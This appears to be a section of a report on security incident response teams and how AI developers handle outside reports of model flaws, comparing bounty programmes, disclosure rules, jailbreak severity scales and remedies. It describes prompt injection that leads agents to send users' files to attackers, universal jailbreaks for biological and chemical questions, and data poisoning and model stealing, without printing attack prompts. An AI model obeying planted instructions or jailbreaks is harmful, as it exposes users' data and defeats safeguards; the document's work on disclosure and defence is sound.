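None of these figures links a PSIRT, or a maturity score, to safer products. Microsoft's advisories show that a large company can publish many fixes, but not how many it would have published with a different kind of team. Biro and colleagues surveyed European PSIRTs about skills and organisation, but did not measure customers' safety.

A simple comparison of companies with and without PSIRTs would be misleading. Companies with PSIRTs tend to be larger and have more products to attack. They also invite vulnerability reports and publish the results, so they may have more CVE entries than a competitor that ignores reports. If a study used CVE entries to measure danger, PSIRTs could appear to cause vulnerabilities.

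A flaw in a shared component would allow a fairer test, because every vendor would have to deal with the same flaw. Suppose 200 vendors use the same image library, and outside assessors rated their PSIRTs a year before someone found a serious flaw in the library. Researchers could record how long each vendor took to release a fix, and how long it took until 90% of its customers' machines had it. They would have to compare vendors of similar size with similar products, because a company that runs a web gallery can fix the flaw for all its users in an afternoon.

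Even then, the vendors with the best-rated PSIRTs might simply have better engineers. Researchers could partly control for this by following the same vendors through several such flaws. If a vendor became faster after founding or enlarging its PSIRT, while similar vendors that made no changes stayed as slow as before, the team would be the most likely reason.

Attacks on customers would be a more direct measure than speed, but they are too rare for a small study. The doorbell company confirms about 144 flaws a year. If attackers use 1.4% of them, it can expect about two exploited flaws a year. A better PSIRT might reduce that to one, but the number could easily change that much by chance. Researchers would need data from hundreds of vendors, or from many years, to tell an improvement from chance.

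They would also need records that vendors usually keep private, including rejected reports and how many machines run each version of the software. A PSIRT can start keeping such records now. For every flaw, the doorbell company could note the date of the report, the date of the fix, and the date when 90% of its doorbells were running the fixed version.

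## What do AI developers do with outside reports of model flaws?

Large AI developers handle reports of ordinary security flaws much as other vendors do, but most send reports about a model's behaviour elsewhere. A model flaw is any behaviour of an AI model that a reporter considers unsafe, harmful or exploitable, whether or not it is a security vulnerability. Examples include a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine and a model ignoring its safety rules because of a jailbreak, a technique for making it do so.

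### Two routes

The security route is for problems such as leaked data, stolen accounts and break-ins to servers. The May 2026 rules of Anthropic's public bug bounty limit it to the company's infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) are out of scope. Meta accepts reports about its language models only if they show a privacy or security problem, such as a way to extract training data. Google launched a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, though Google still encourages people to report them.

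Companies have given reasons for the split. OpenAI said in 2024 that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* points out that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session. Duplicate jailbreaks are also hard to identify, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid, and a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks.

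These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak. They are weaker reasons for not promising a prompt acknowledgement.

### Two reports to one company

Suppose a student finds that changing a number in a web address on Anthropic's site opens another customer's files. The student demonstrates this with two test accounts and submits a working proof of concept through HackerOne. Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days, evaluate it promptly and tell the student if it confirms the flaw. It then fixes or mitigates the flaw as far as feasible and may pay a bounty. If it announces the flaw, it offers the student credit. This process is close to FIRST's for one finder and one vendor.

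Suppose a nurse notices that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, often gives the wrong dose of a children's medicine. The bug bounty doesn't cover this. Its rules give an email address for jailbreaks and similar safety concerns, and reports should include enough detail to replicate the problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives a different address for these reports, and Anthropic still listed that address in July 2026. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* describes a web form, but it is for jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats.

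Anthropic doesn't state a response time for any of these three channels. The nurse's email may well reach someone who can help, but the nurse can't know when to expect an answer or whether Anthropic will tell other users about the problem.

### Flaws that fit both routes

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in, for example, a web page or an email, and a model follows it as if it were a genuine instruction. If an AI agent (a model that can act on a user's behalf) reads such a page and sends the user's files to the attacker, the model's behaviour has caused an ordinary data theft.

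Microsoft has published a bug bar for AI flaws that gives sample severity criteria, which FIRST's framework lacks. A prompt injection is Critical if the attacker can take another user's data without that user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click on something. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers up to $8,000 for a complete report in this category, compared with $30,000 for the worst code injection flaws. Attacks that affect only the attacker do not normally earn a bounty.

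OpenAI (2026) started a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for risks that may not meet the definition of a security vulnerability. It covers prompt injections that hijack another person's agent, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. The reward can reach $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams triage the reports and can pass them to each other, so a finder who picks the wrong programme doesn't have to start again. The 50% threshold makes reports easier to reproduce but leaves out some dangerous attacks. For example, an attack that works 30% of the time would succeed against about 300 of 1,000 agents.

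xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, groups prompt injection with jailbreaks and asks people to email its AI safety team about both. For security flaws it uses the HackerOne programme of the social network X, and X excludes "model issues" from that programme. A finder could therefore report the same kind of data theft to three companies and find it out of scope at one of them.

Microsoft comes closest to having a single route for all reports. A finder reporting harmful content uses the same portal as everyone else and selects "AI derived harm". Microsoft then decides whether the issue is in scope, based on factors such as how detailed the model's answer was and whether the information was already available. It does not rate the severity of content issues, so a finder may learn that Microsoft will investigate but not how urgent it considers the problem.

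Microsoft also tells finders to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its policy on CVE numbers and encourages people to report them through "dedicated channels". A Copilot user may not know whether a bad answer comes from OpenAI's model or from Microsoft's software around it. Under FIRST's framework, a vendor in Microsoft's position would itself pass the report upstream.

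### How the developers compare

The dates in the first table are those of the rules, or of the announcement in Google's case.

| Developer | Date | Security flaws | Model behaviour | Published rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2025 and March 2026 | Bounty on Bugcrowd, or email | Safety bounty for certain risks; other channels for the rest | Up to $7,500 for safety reports |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Bounty on HackerOne | Email; separate bounty for some jailbreaks | Up to $35,000 for a jailbreak |
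| Google | October 2025 | Bounty for AI products | Reports welcome, but outside the bounty | Up to $20,000, with $30,000 also reported |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | October 2026 | Online portal | Same portal, under "AI derived harm" | $100 to $30,000 for security flaws |
| Meta | Undated | Web form | Other feedback channels | At least $500 for security flaws |
| xAI | Expired June 2026 | X's bounty on HackerOne, or email | Email to the safety team | $250 to $20,000 for security flaws |

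The $30,000 figure for Google comes from TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, also runs a bug bounty on HackerOne. The bounty's first stage covers only the targets that Alibaba lists. Finders can report flaws in some of its other websites and services through the company's own security platform.

The second table shows what five of the developers promise people who report security flaws.

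| Developer | First reply | Legal protection | Publication by the finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Aims for 3 business days | Safe harbour in its 2024 bounty rules | After a fix or sufficient mitigation, on an agreed schedule |
| Anthropic | 3 business days | No legal action over good-faith research under the policy | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No time in the bounty rules | Separate safe harbour terms | Under its coordinated disclosure policy |
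| Meta | Confirmation on submission; no deadline for a further reply | No lawsuit or complaint to the police if the finder follows the rules | After a "reasonable time" |
| X, for xAI | Tries for 2 business days, and 10 for triage | No clause in the bounty rules | After X closes the report |

The legal promises are less certain for people who test models. Anthropic protects research that follows its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. Meta's *Terms & conditions* authorise testing of in-scope products. Someone who deliberately gets a chatbot to break its rules probably needs a clear promise more than the student with two test accounts does, but gets a vaguer one. By contrast, xAI limits any damages a finder could claim from it to $200.

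None of the publication rules in the table sets a fixed deadline. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. Waiting can work for the student's flaw, which an engineer might fix in a day. But Google suspects that jailbreaks in general have no complete fix. If so, a researcher who applied the same rule to a jailbreak could wait indefinitely.

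### Bounties for flaws in safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for reports of a narrow class of jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers new universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful questions. Anthropic gives participants a set of questions about biological threats, and the jailbreak has to produce detailed answers to them. The company pays up to $35,000 per jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Researchers apply through HackerOne, and Anthropic gives those it accepts free access to a test version of its latest model.

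OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) was more like a contest. Researchers could apply from 25 August to 15 September, and testing began on 16 September. The first person to find a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten biology and chemistry questions without triggering moderation would win $25,000. The first team to do it with several prompts would win $10,000. OpenAI promised nothing to anyone who succeeded later, but it could give smaller awards for partial success. Anthropic pays for each new jailbreak, which gives people more reason to keep looking after the first success.

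These are the sums on offer, and only broader totals are available for actual payments. Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by October 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) reports payments of more than $2.3 million for flaws in all its products. Meta rewarded nearly 600 of almost 10,000 reports in 2024, or about 6%, so a developer that opened a bounty to every kind of bad answer would need many people to read the reports.

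A fixed list of questions solves part of the problem that OpenAI described in 2024. The judges don't have to argue about whether a jailbreak matters, because they have already decided which answers are dangerous. But neither programme would pay for the nurse's report, even though a wrong dose could soon hurt someone.

Anthropic's participants must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not reveal a jailbreak outside the programme without permission, even after Anthropic has resolved it. There is a good argument for secrecy about biological threats, but if a jailbreak also works on another company's model, a participant would apparently need permission to warn that company. Anthropic's general bounty rules, by contrast, allow researchers to report similar flaws to other organisations. Anthropic could pass on the warning itself, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry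 body it helped to found. An explicit exception for private reports to other developers would be simpler.

Finders can also report flaws to a third party. 0DIN's *Program Scope* describes a Mozilla-run bounty that pays $500 to $15,000 for flaws in other companies' AI products. 0DIN sorts reports by whether the attacker can read, write or run something through an application. If the attack changes only the model's output, it counts as a model flaw, and 0DIN may still pay for it. 0DIN accepts reports on several versions of GPT and Grok but excludes some types of Grok jailbreak.

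### Who is responsible inside the company

Microsoft is the clearest example. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which includes the company's PSIRT, receives reports of both security flaws and harmful content. It can't accept reports of child sexual abuse material, which must go through other channels. Microsoft also has an AI Incident Detection and Response team under Phillip Misner. When someone used stolen customer credentials to make sexualised images of celebrities, the team revoked the credentials, found that more were circulating and escalated the case to a company-wide response.

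OpenAI has separate bounty teams for safety and security, and xAI has a safety team with its own mailbox. Anthropic's reporting rules give addresses but don't identify the team that reads the reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI don't use the name PSIRT in their reporting rules or name an executive to whom a finder could appeal. They may well have people who do this work under other titles, but a finder whose report doesn't clearly belong to safety or security needs to know who can settle the matter.

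OpenAI can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, but it generally does so only for software it distributes, such as programs that customers install, and not for flaws on its servers. If it fixed a serious data leak in the hosted version of ChatGPT, customers might therefore find no CVE entry for it. Microsoft and Google Cloud now assign CVE numbers to critical flaws on their servers as well.

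AI developers have also rarely given people public credit for reporting model flaws. In early 2025, Microsoft's *Acknowledgements* for AI listed only one report, dated 31 January and described only as "AI safety".

### What happened to some real reports

In December 2024 a researcher published several flaws in Grok that attackers could use to manipulate its answers and leak information. According to the account Willison quotes in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, the researcher had reported the flaws privately and answered xAI's questions about their severity for several weeks. xAI then closed all the reports as "Informational".

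xAI currently pays nothing for reports with that rating. X doesn't publish reports it marks "Informative", so the public probably wouldn't have learned of this one if the researcher had kept quiet. X's rules at the time already excluded model issues, which may explain the decision, but a rule meant for bad answers is a poor reason to close a report about leaked information. OpenAI would now consider such a report under its safety bounty if the attack were reliable enough.

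A report to Meta went better. According to Dataconomy, Meta fixed a bug in its Meta AI chatbot in January 2025 and rewarded the researcher who reported it. A Meta spokesperson said the company had found no evidence of abuse. Meta pays only for reports of privacy and security problems, so it evidently handled this one as a security report.

Reports of harmful output are harder to settle. In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard demonstrated a jailbreak, which it had already used on ChatGPT, that made Grok produce sexual and violent images, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Grok kept refusing when Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed. A developer's employee who tried the prompt only once or twice could easily have rejected the report in good faith.

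SpaceXAI, as Grok's developer is now called, did not respond to Axios. Its terms of service warn that the model may produce sexual or violent content in response to some prompts, so the company might not have considered every image a flaw. Axios doesn't report whether Mindgard told the company first, so the lack of a response is not good evidence of how SpaceXAI treats finders, although it left users without an explanation.

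### Outside assessments

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, compared seven developers to see whether they offered bounties for flaws in the models themselves (*Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities*, 2025). It found that Anthropic had paid up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks. Google rewarded some attacks on models but not jailbreaks, and Meta restricted its bounty to privacy and security. The institute listed "None" for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

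Parts of the comparison are out of date because Anthropic has raised its maximum reward to $35,000, Google has replaced its rules, and OpenAI has added its safety bounty. The comparison also covers what companies offer, which is easier to check than how they treat the reports they get.

After the security firm Wiz told DeepSeek about a serious exposure, the company "promptly secured" it, according to Wiz's account in Brodsky's *DeepSeek's rise prompts essential security dialogue*. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists a later case in which a flaw let an attacker run code in the browser through DeepSeek's chat service. MITRE, which runs the CVE list, assigned the flaw a number, but the entry is marked as disputed because some third parties consider the behaviour intended. A public bug bar would have given both sides criteria for judging the behaviour.

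In April 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads CISA's branch for vulnerability response and coordination, urged AI companies to play a larger role in the CVE programme, according to SecurityBrief's *FIRST conference highlights AI & CVE disclosure push* (2026). Cerkovnik's argument was mainly about AI tools that find flaws in other software, but it applies at least as well to flaws in the AI companies' own products.

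### Reporting incidents to the state

Two American states require AI developers to report some incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours. It applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework describing how it complies with SB 53, including how it responds to safety incidents.

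These duties concern severe events. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. The nurse's report about a wrong dose would not qualify, and neither would a new jailbreak that nobody had used to cause such harm. Developers send the required reports to the state, and neither law requires them to reply to the person who found the flaw.

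A developer still has a legal reason to read reports from finders. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and an outsider may notice it first. If the outsider's warning sits unread in a safety mailbox for a month, the state will hear about the incident at least a month late.

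## Which parts of the framework fit model flaws, and which do not?

Half of FIRST's 28 services apply to model flaws with little change. Twelve need adapting, mostly because a model can answer the same question differently each time and rarely has a faulty line of code to correct. Remedy planning and remediation only partly work, because developers seldom have a complete fix and cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

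| Service | Fit | What changes for a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Internal stakeholders | Carries over | Add the people who train, test and filter the model |
| 1.2 Finder community | Carries over | Include nurses, teachers and other experts outside security |
| 1.3 Other communities and organisations | Adapt | Add rival AI developers and AI incident databases |
| 1.4 Downstream stakeholders | Adapt | List the companies that build products on the model |
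| 1.5 Incident communications | Carries over | None |
| 1.6 Recognition and rewards | Carries over | Give credit without publishing dangerous prompts |
| 1.7 Stakeholder metrics | Carries over | None |
| 2.1 Intake of reports | Carries over | Warn people not to send illegal images |
| 2.2 Unreported vulnerabilities | Carries over | Watch social media, where many people post jailbreaks |
| 2.3 Component vulnerabilities | Adapt | List base models, filters, instructions and connected tools |
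| 2.4 New vulnerabilities | Carries over | Test behaviour as well as code |
| 2.5 Discovery metrics | Adapt | Count groups of related reports |
| 3.1 Qualification | Adapt | Write a new bug bar |
| 3.2 Established finders | Adapt | Give priority, but still measure how often the flaw appears |
| 3.3 Reproduction | Adapt | Repeat the test many times |
| 4.1 Remedy release plan | Partly breaks | No way to update or recall downloaded copies |
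| 4.2 Remediation | Partly breaks | Most fixes only make the flaw rarer |
| 4.3 Incident handling | Carries over | Decide who may switch the model off |
| 4.4 Release metrics | Adapt | Measure the flaw before and after the fix, and harmless requests blocked |
| 5.1 Notification | Adapt | Tell companies that use the model, even without a complete fix |
| 5.2 Coordination | Adapt | Test other developers' models for the same flaw |
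| 5.3 Disclosure | Adapt | Give dates and rates as well as versions |
| 5.4 Disclosure metrics | Adapt | Include notices without CVE numbers |
| 6.1 to 6.5 Training and feedback | Carry over | Add statistics and harms outside security |

### Contact points, credit and executive support

A finder needs an address to report to and a prompt reply, whether the flaw is in a program's code or in a chatbot's answers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and apparently received only an automatic reply. The email included screenshots with redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. FIRST's ordinary advice to check every mailbox regularly and acknowledge reports promptly would have been enough here.

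In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Many AI researchers did not know that they could report flaws to OpenAI and Anthropic, and developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. A single published address, with someone to sort the messages, would solve much of this.

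Intake needs one addition, because some models can produce sexual images of children and even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Storing such a report on an isolated, encrypted computer, as FIRST advises for sensitive material, doesn't make possessing it legal. The reporting page therefore has to tell people where to take these cases before they can attach a file, which few of the 12 systems did.

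Executive sponsorship probably matters more for model flaws than for ordinary ones, because a company's lawyers may prefer not to have model flaws on record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that such records could help people sue a developer for negligence. An executive who has signed a mandate can still insist that the team answer reports. Ignoring a report is also a poor legal defence if the finder has kept a copy.

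Crediting the finder of a model flaw is as easy as crediting the finder of a software flaw, except that confidentiality agreements can interfere. The agreement for OpenAI's biology bounty covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. A notice with the finder's name, the date and the broad type of flaw would give an attacker very little useful information.

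### Microsoft's bug bar for AI

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a machine learning supplement to Microsoft's bug bar. Microsoft's current bug bar for AI covers prompt injections, attacks on a model's training, and attempts to extract information from the model.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Plants bad examples in the training data | Critical if the model's output affects other users; Low if it affects only the attacker |
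| Model stealing | Builds a working copy from the model's answers | Critical if the model is confidential; Low if it is public |
| Training data reconstruction | Recovers records from the training data | Important if they are confidential; Low if they are public |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | Moderate if the data are confidential; Low otherwise |
| Input extraction | Gets another user's messages | Important if they are confidential; Low otherwise |
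| Prompt extraction | Gets the model's standing instructions | Not in scope |

Most of these ratings depend on whose data or decisions the attacker can reach. An analyst can usually establish this, so two analysts are likely to agree. The last row also saves work, because people often report obtaining a chatbot's standing instructions. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its own chatbot.

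The bug bar assigns no severity to harmful answers that an attacker provokes. Microsoft assesses those separately under its responsible AI principles. The nurse's report about a wrong dose of children's medicine fits the bug bar even less, because it doesn't involve an attacker.

### Which harmful answers count as vulnerabilities?

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI exclude most harmful answers from their vulnerability programmes. Longpre and colleagues prefer a broader category, the flaw, which they define as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition resembles ISO's definition of a vulnerability, with safety added. The problem the nurse reported qualifies, since any developer of a general chatbot has at least an implicit policy against recommending wrong doses.

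The narrower view is more practical because almost any bad answer could violate some implicit policy, so a team that promised to fix every flaw would never finish. But the choice of word affects finders, because response times and promises not to sue often apply only to vulnerabilities. A developer could reserve "vulnerability" for cases in which an attacker gains access to something, and still offer a prompt reply, legal protection and credit for every model flaw it accepts. It would then need a way to rank those flaws.

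CVSS is a poor choice for that. Suppose a jailbreak gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. The attacker has read nobody's files, changed nothing and left the service running, so all three impact values are None and the base score is 0. An analyst could argue that the chatbot's answers have lost some integrity and choose Low, which has a value of 0.22. With the same exploitability as the web gallery's flaw, the calculation in version 3.1 would be:

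- Impact = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412
- Impact + exploitability = 1.412 + 3.887 = 5.299
- Base score = 5.3, or Medium

A jailbreak that only made the chatbot swear would get the same 5.3. Intigriti, a bug bounty company, similarly holds that CVSS is still the right tool for many AI security findings, but that AI safety needs a customer-specific approach.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model after Amazon researchers reportedly found a jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended access to the model worldwide. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the episode showed that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and SecurityBrief UK reported on the draft in early July.

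The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic determines the level by adding up scores on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Even experts work much faster, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on one vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
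| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or the finder keeps it secret | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer does not expect a fix soon, or if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

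Unlike a CVSS base score, a jailbreak's CJS rating can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used software library. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. It would now be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Measuring jailbreaks against existing tools keeps teams from panicking over information that attackers already have. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic found that several less capable models could reproduce what the Fable 5 jailbreak had produced. But the method works poorly when rivals release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. Each developer can say that a jailbreak of its model adds little to what the other models already offer, and all the jailbreaks can end up with low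 scores.

Resilient Cyber has two other criticisms. The first is that the four axes leave out what the model can do in a particular product, although a jailbroken agent with access to a company's servers is far more dangerous than a jailbroken customer-service chatbot. The second is that companies shouldn't own the scale used to assess their models. The newsletter prefers OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8, which also covers data poisoning and misaligned agents. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, but the point about ownership is sound, because a developer that boasts about its safeguards has a reason to score jailbreaks low.

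In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating for AI jailbreaks based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). A shared scale should make developers' ratings easier to compare. It doesn't settle ownership, because the forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

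None of this helps with the nurse's report, since Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks. *CORTEX* (2025) proposes a broader scale that covers 29 groups of technical vulnerability and is based on more than 1,200 cases in the AI Incident Database. Past cases are probably a better guide to wrong medical advice than to a biological attack that has never happened, so a developer may need both kinds of scale.

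### Reproducing a flaw that appears only sometimes

An engineer can often confirm a software flaw by triggering it once or twice. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the nurse's question might get 49 safe answers and then a dangerous one. If a flaw appears in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a flaw that appears in 2% of runs, 149 runs give a chance of just over 95%.

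| Share of runs with the flaw | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of missing it in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 29 | 35% |
| 2% | 149 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99% |

An employee who asks the nurse's question ten times and sees no wrong dose therefore has little reason to close the report.

One wrong dose confirms the flaw, but to set priorities the team also needs to know how common it is. If the team asks the question 500 times and gets ten wrong doses, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. If 10,000 parents ask the question each month, roughly 110 to 360 of them will get a wrong dose.

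Testing a fix takes even more runs. After 149 runs without a wrong dose, the true rate of wrong doses could still be almost 2%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.2%, the team needs about 1,500 clean runs. Reading that many answers would be tedious, so another model could mark them while a pharmacist checks a sample.

Rare flaws can still be serious when someone is looking for them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a 1.4% chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons will break GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards, and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. At 1.4%, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a method that fails once may keep failing, but a low rate still offers little protection against a patient attacker.

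The team also has to test the same system the finder used. Claude comes in several models, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, version, access route and location, but most forms only have a field for the model's name. A hosted model may also have changed since the finder used it, so the developer should keep old versions for testing.

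For a model flaw, following FIRST's advice to look for variants means rewording the question and trying other languages, ages and medicines. A trusted finder's report can be handled first, but it still needs these tests, because the developer can't tell whether a fix worked without knowing how often the model failed before it.

### Remedies that only partly work

AI developers have less reliable ways to fix a model flaw than software engineers have to fix a bug. A software engineer can add a missing size check and be fairly sure that one particular attack no longer works.

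| Remedy | Advantage | Limits and possible new faults |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests or answers | Leaves the model itself unchanged | Misses some reworded requests and blocks some harmless ones |
| New standing instructions | Quick to change | The model may ignore them, or become too cautious about related questions |
| Retraining | Can change the behaviour itself | Slow, and may change unrelated answers |
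| Withdrawal | Stops all use of a hosted model | Takes the model away from everyone; no effect on downloaded copies |

After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISI, a US government testing centre, confirmed this, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. But Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5's filters also block many harmless requests, because it set them to stop anything that doesn't look clearly safe. Resilient Cyber reports that using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks triggered the filters.

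An accurate filter can still block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot receives a million security questions a day, of which 100 are attempts to plan an attack. A filter that catches 99% of those attempts and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else will block 99 harmful questions and 9,999 harmless ones. FIRST advises checking that a remedy has broken nothing else, and this check therefore needs a new test, using a fixed set of harmless requests that the model should still answer.

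Google objects to disclosure programmes for jailbreaks because fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both can be right. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can resist every hostile prompt, but a developer can block a particular technique within weeks, as Anthropic did. A policy for model flaws should promise to reduce a reported flaw by a certain date, but should not promise to eliminate it.

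These limits are better documented for some risks than for others. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) documents known weaknesses in Forum members' safeguards, but concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, so a team that receives the nurse's report will have to do more of its own testing.

Withdrawing a hosted model comes closest to a complete remedy, but it can also cut off legitimate users. When Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so everyone lost access, including people who used the model to defend their own systems.

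A developer can't withdraw a model once it has released the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It can publish a better version and ask people to switch, as the picture company asked owners to update their frames. But people can keep the old copy, share it and remove any filters. FIRST's remedy services come too late for the worst flaws in such a model, so the developer has to do most of its testing before release.

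Partial fixes also mean that teams use FIRST's risk acceptance process routinely. For each flaw that remains, a named executive should sign an entry with the measured rate, the likely harm and a review date. The review should come sooner if the model gains new abilities, since the same jailbreak can then become more dangerous.

### Advisories for a model that keeps changing

Under FIRST's sample rule, a developer would announce few flaws in a hosted model, but people may already have acted on a bad answer. If a chatbot gave a parent the wrong dose for a medicine last week, the parent needs to know, even if the chatbot now gives the right one. The developer may be able to find the affected conversations and warn those users directly, if its privacy rules allow it.

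Version numbers are less useful in these notices than in software advisories, because a developer can change a hosted model's filters or instructions without changing the name that users see. Each notice should give the dates when the flaw was present, the affected products, and the flaw's measured rate before and after the fix. A notice about a dangerous jailbreak should leave out the prompt. Companies that build on the model also need release notes, because a new filter can break their products.

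CVE numbers fit some AI flaws well. If an agent can send one customer's files to another, the product has a distinct flaw that a vendor can fix and an administrator can look up. A jailbreak is harder to list because it can be worded in many ways, and it isn't clear whether each wording should get its own number. Longpre and colleagues designed their reports to work with the CVE list for traditional security flaws and with AVID, a separate database, for flaws specific to AI. This division seems sensible as long as customers know to search both.

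The root cause of a model flaw can also be hard to identify. Alec Summers of MITRE said in April 2026 that organisations need to know why a vulnerability exists to prevent another, according to SecurityBrief. Vendors increasingly give this information in CVE entries by choosing from a standard list of software weaknesses. But a developer may know that a model gives the wrong dose in 2% of runs without knowing why, in which case the advisory should say that the cause is unknown.

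### Flaws shared by several developers

A jailbreak often works on models from several companies, even if they share no code. A bill of materials won't show which models are affected, so someone has to try the prompt on each one. The finder usually has to do this testing and notify the other developers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors.

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed an AI equivalent of the coordinated disclosure that security researchers had practised for 30 years. They argued that the existing system had no precedent for judging the impact of flaws in machine learning. In 2025 Longpre and other researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for outside testers and shared coordination. Standard reports save developers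 from asking for missing details, and testers need legal protection because testing for harmful answers can break a developer's rules.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could tag reports and let organisations subscribe to the tags they need. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", for instance, and a government agency to "Impacts: Cybersecurity".

CERT/CC has coordinated responses to software flaws since 1988, so it has much of the necessary experience. It has begun to handle AI vulnerabilities too, as have CISA and MITRE. Its form accepts vulnerabilities in any company's system and allows anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, which developers need to know to set priorities. But CERT/CC's form covers only vulnerabilities, so it leaves out the nurse's case. Also, few AI researchers know about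 CERT/CC.

FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, tries to connect these organisations. Two of its authors work at CERT. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the nurse had spotted the wrong doses in time, the answer to all three would be no, and the tool would treat the report as a hazard. A finder can fill in up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, and MITRE's has 53.

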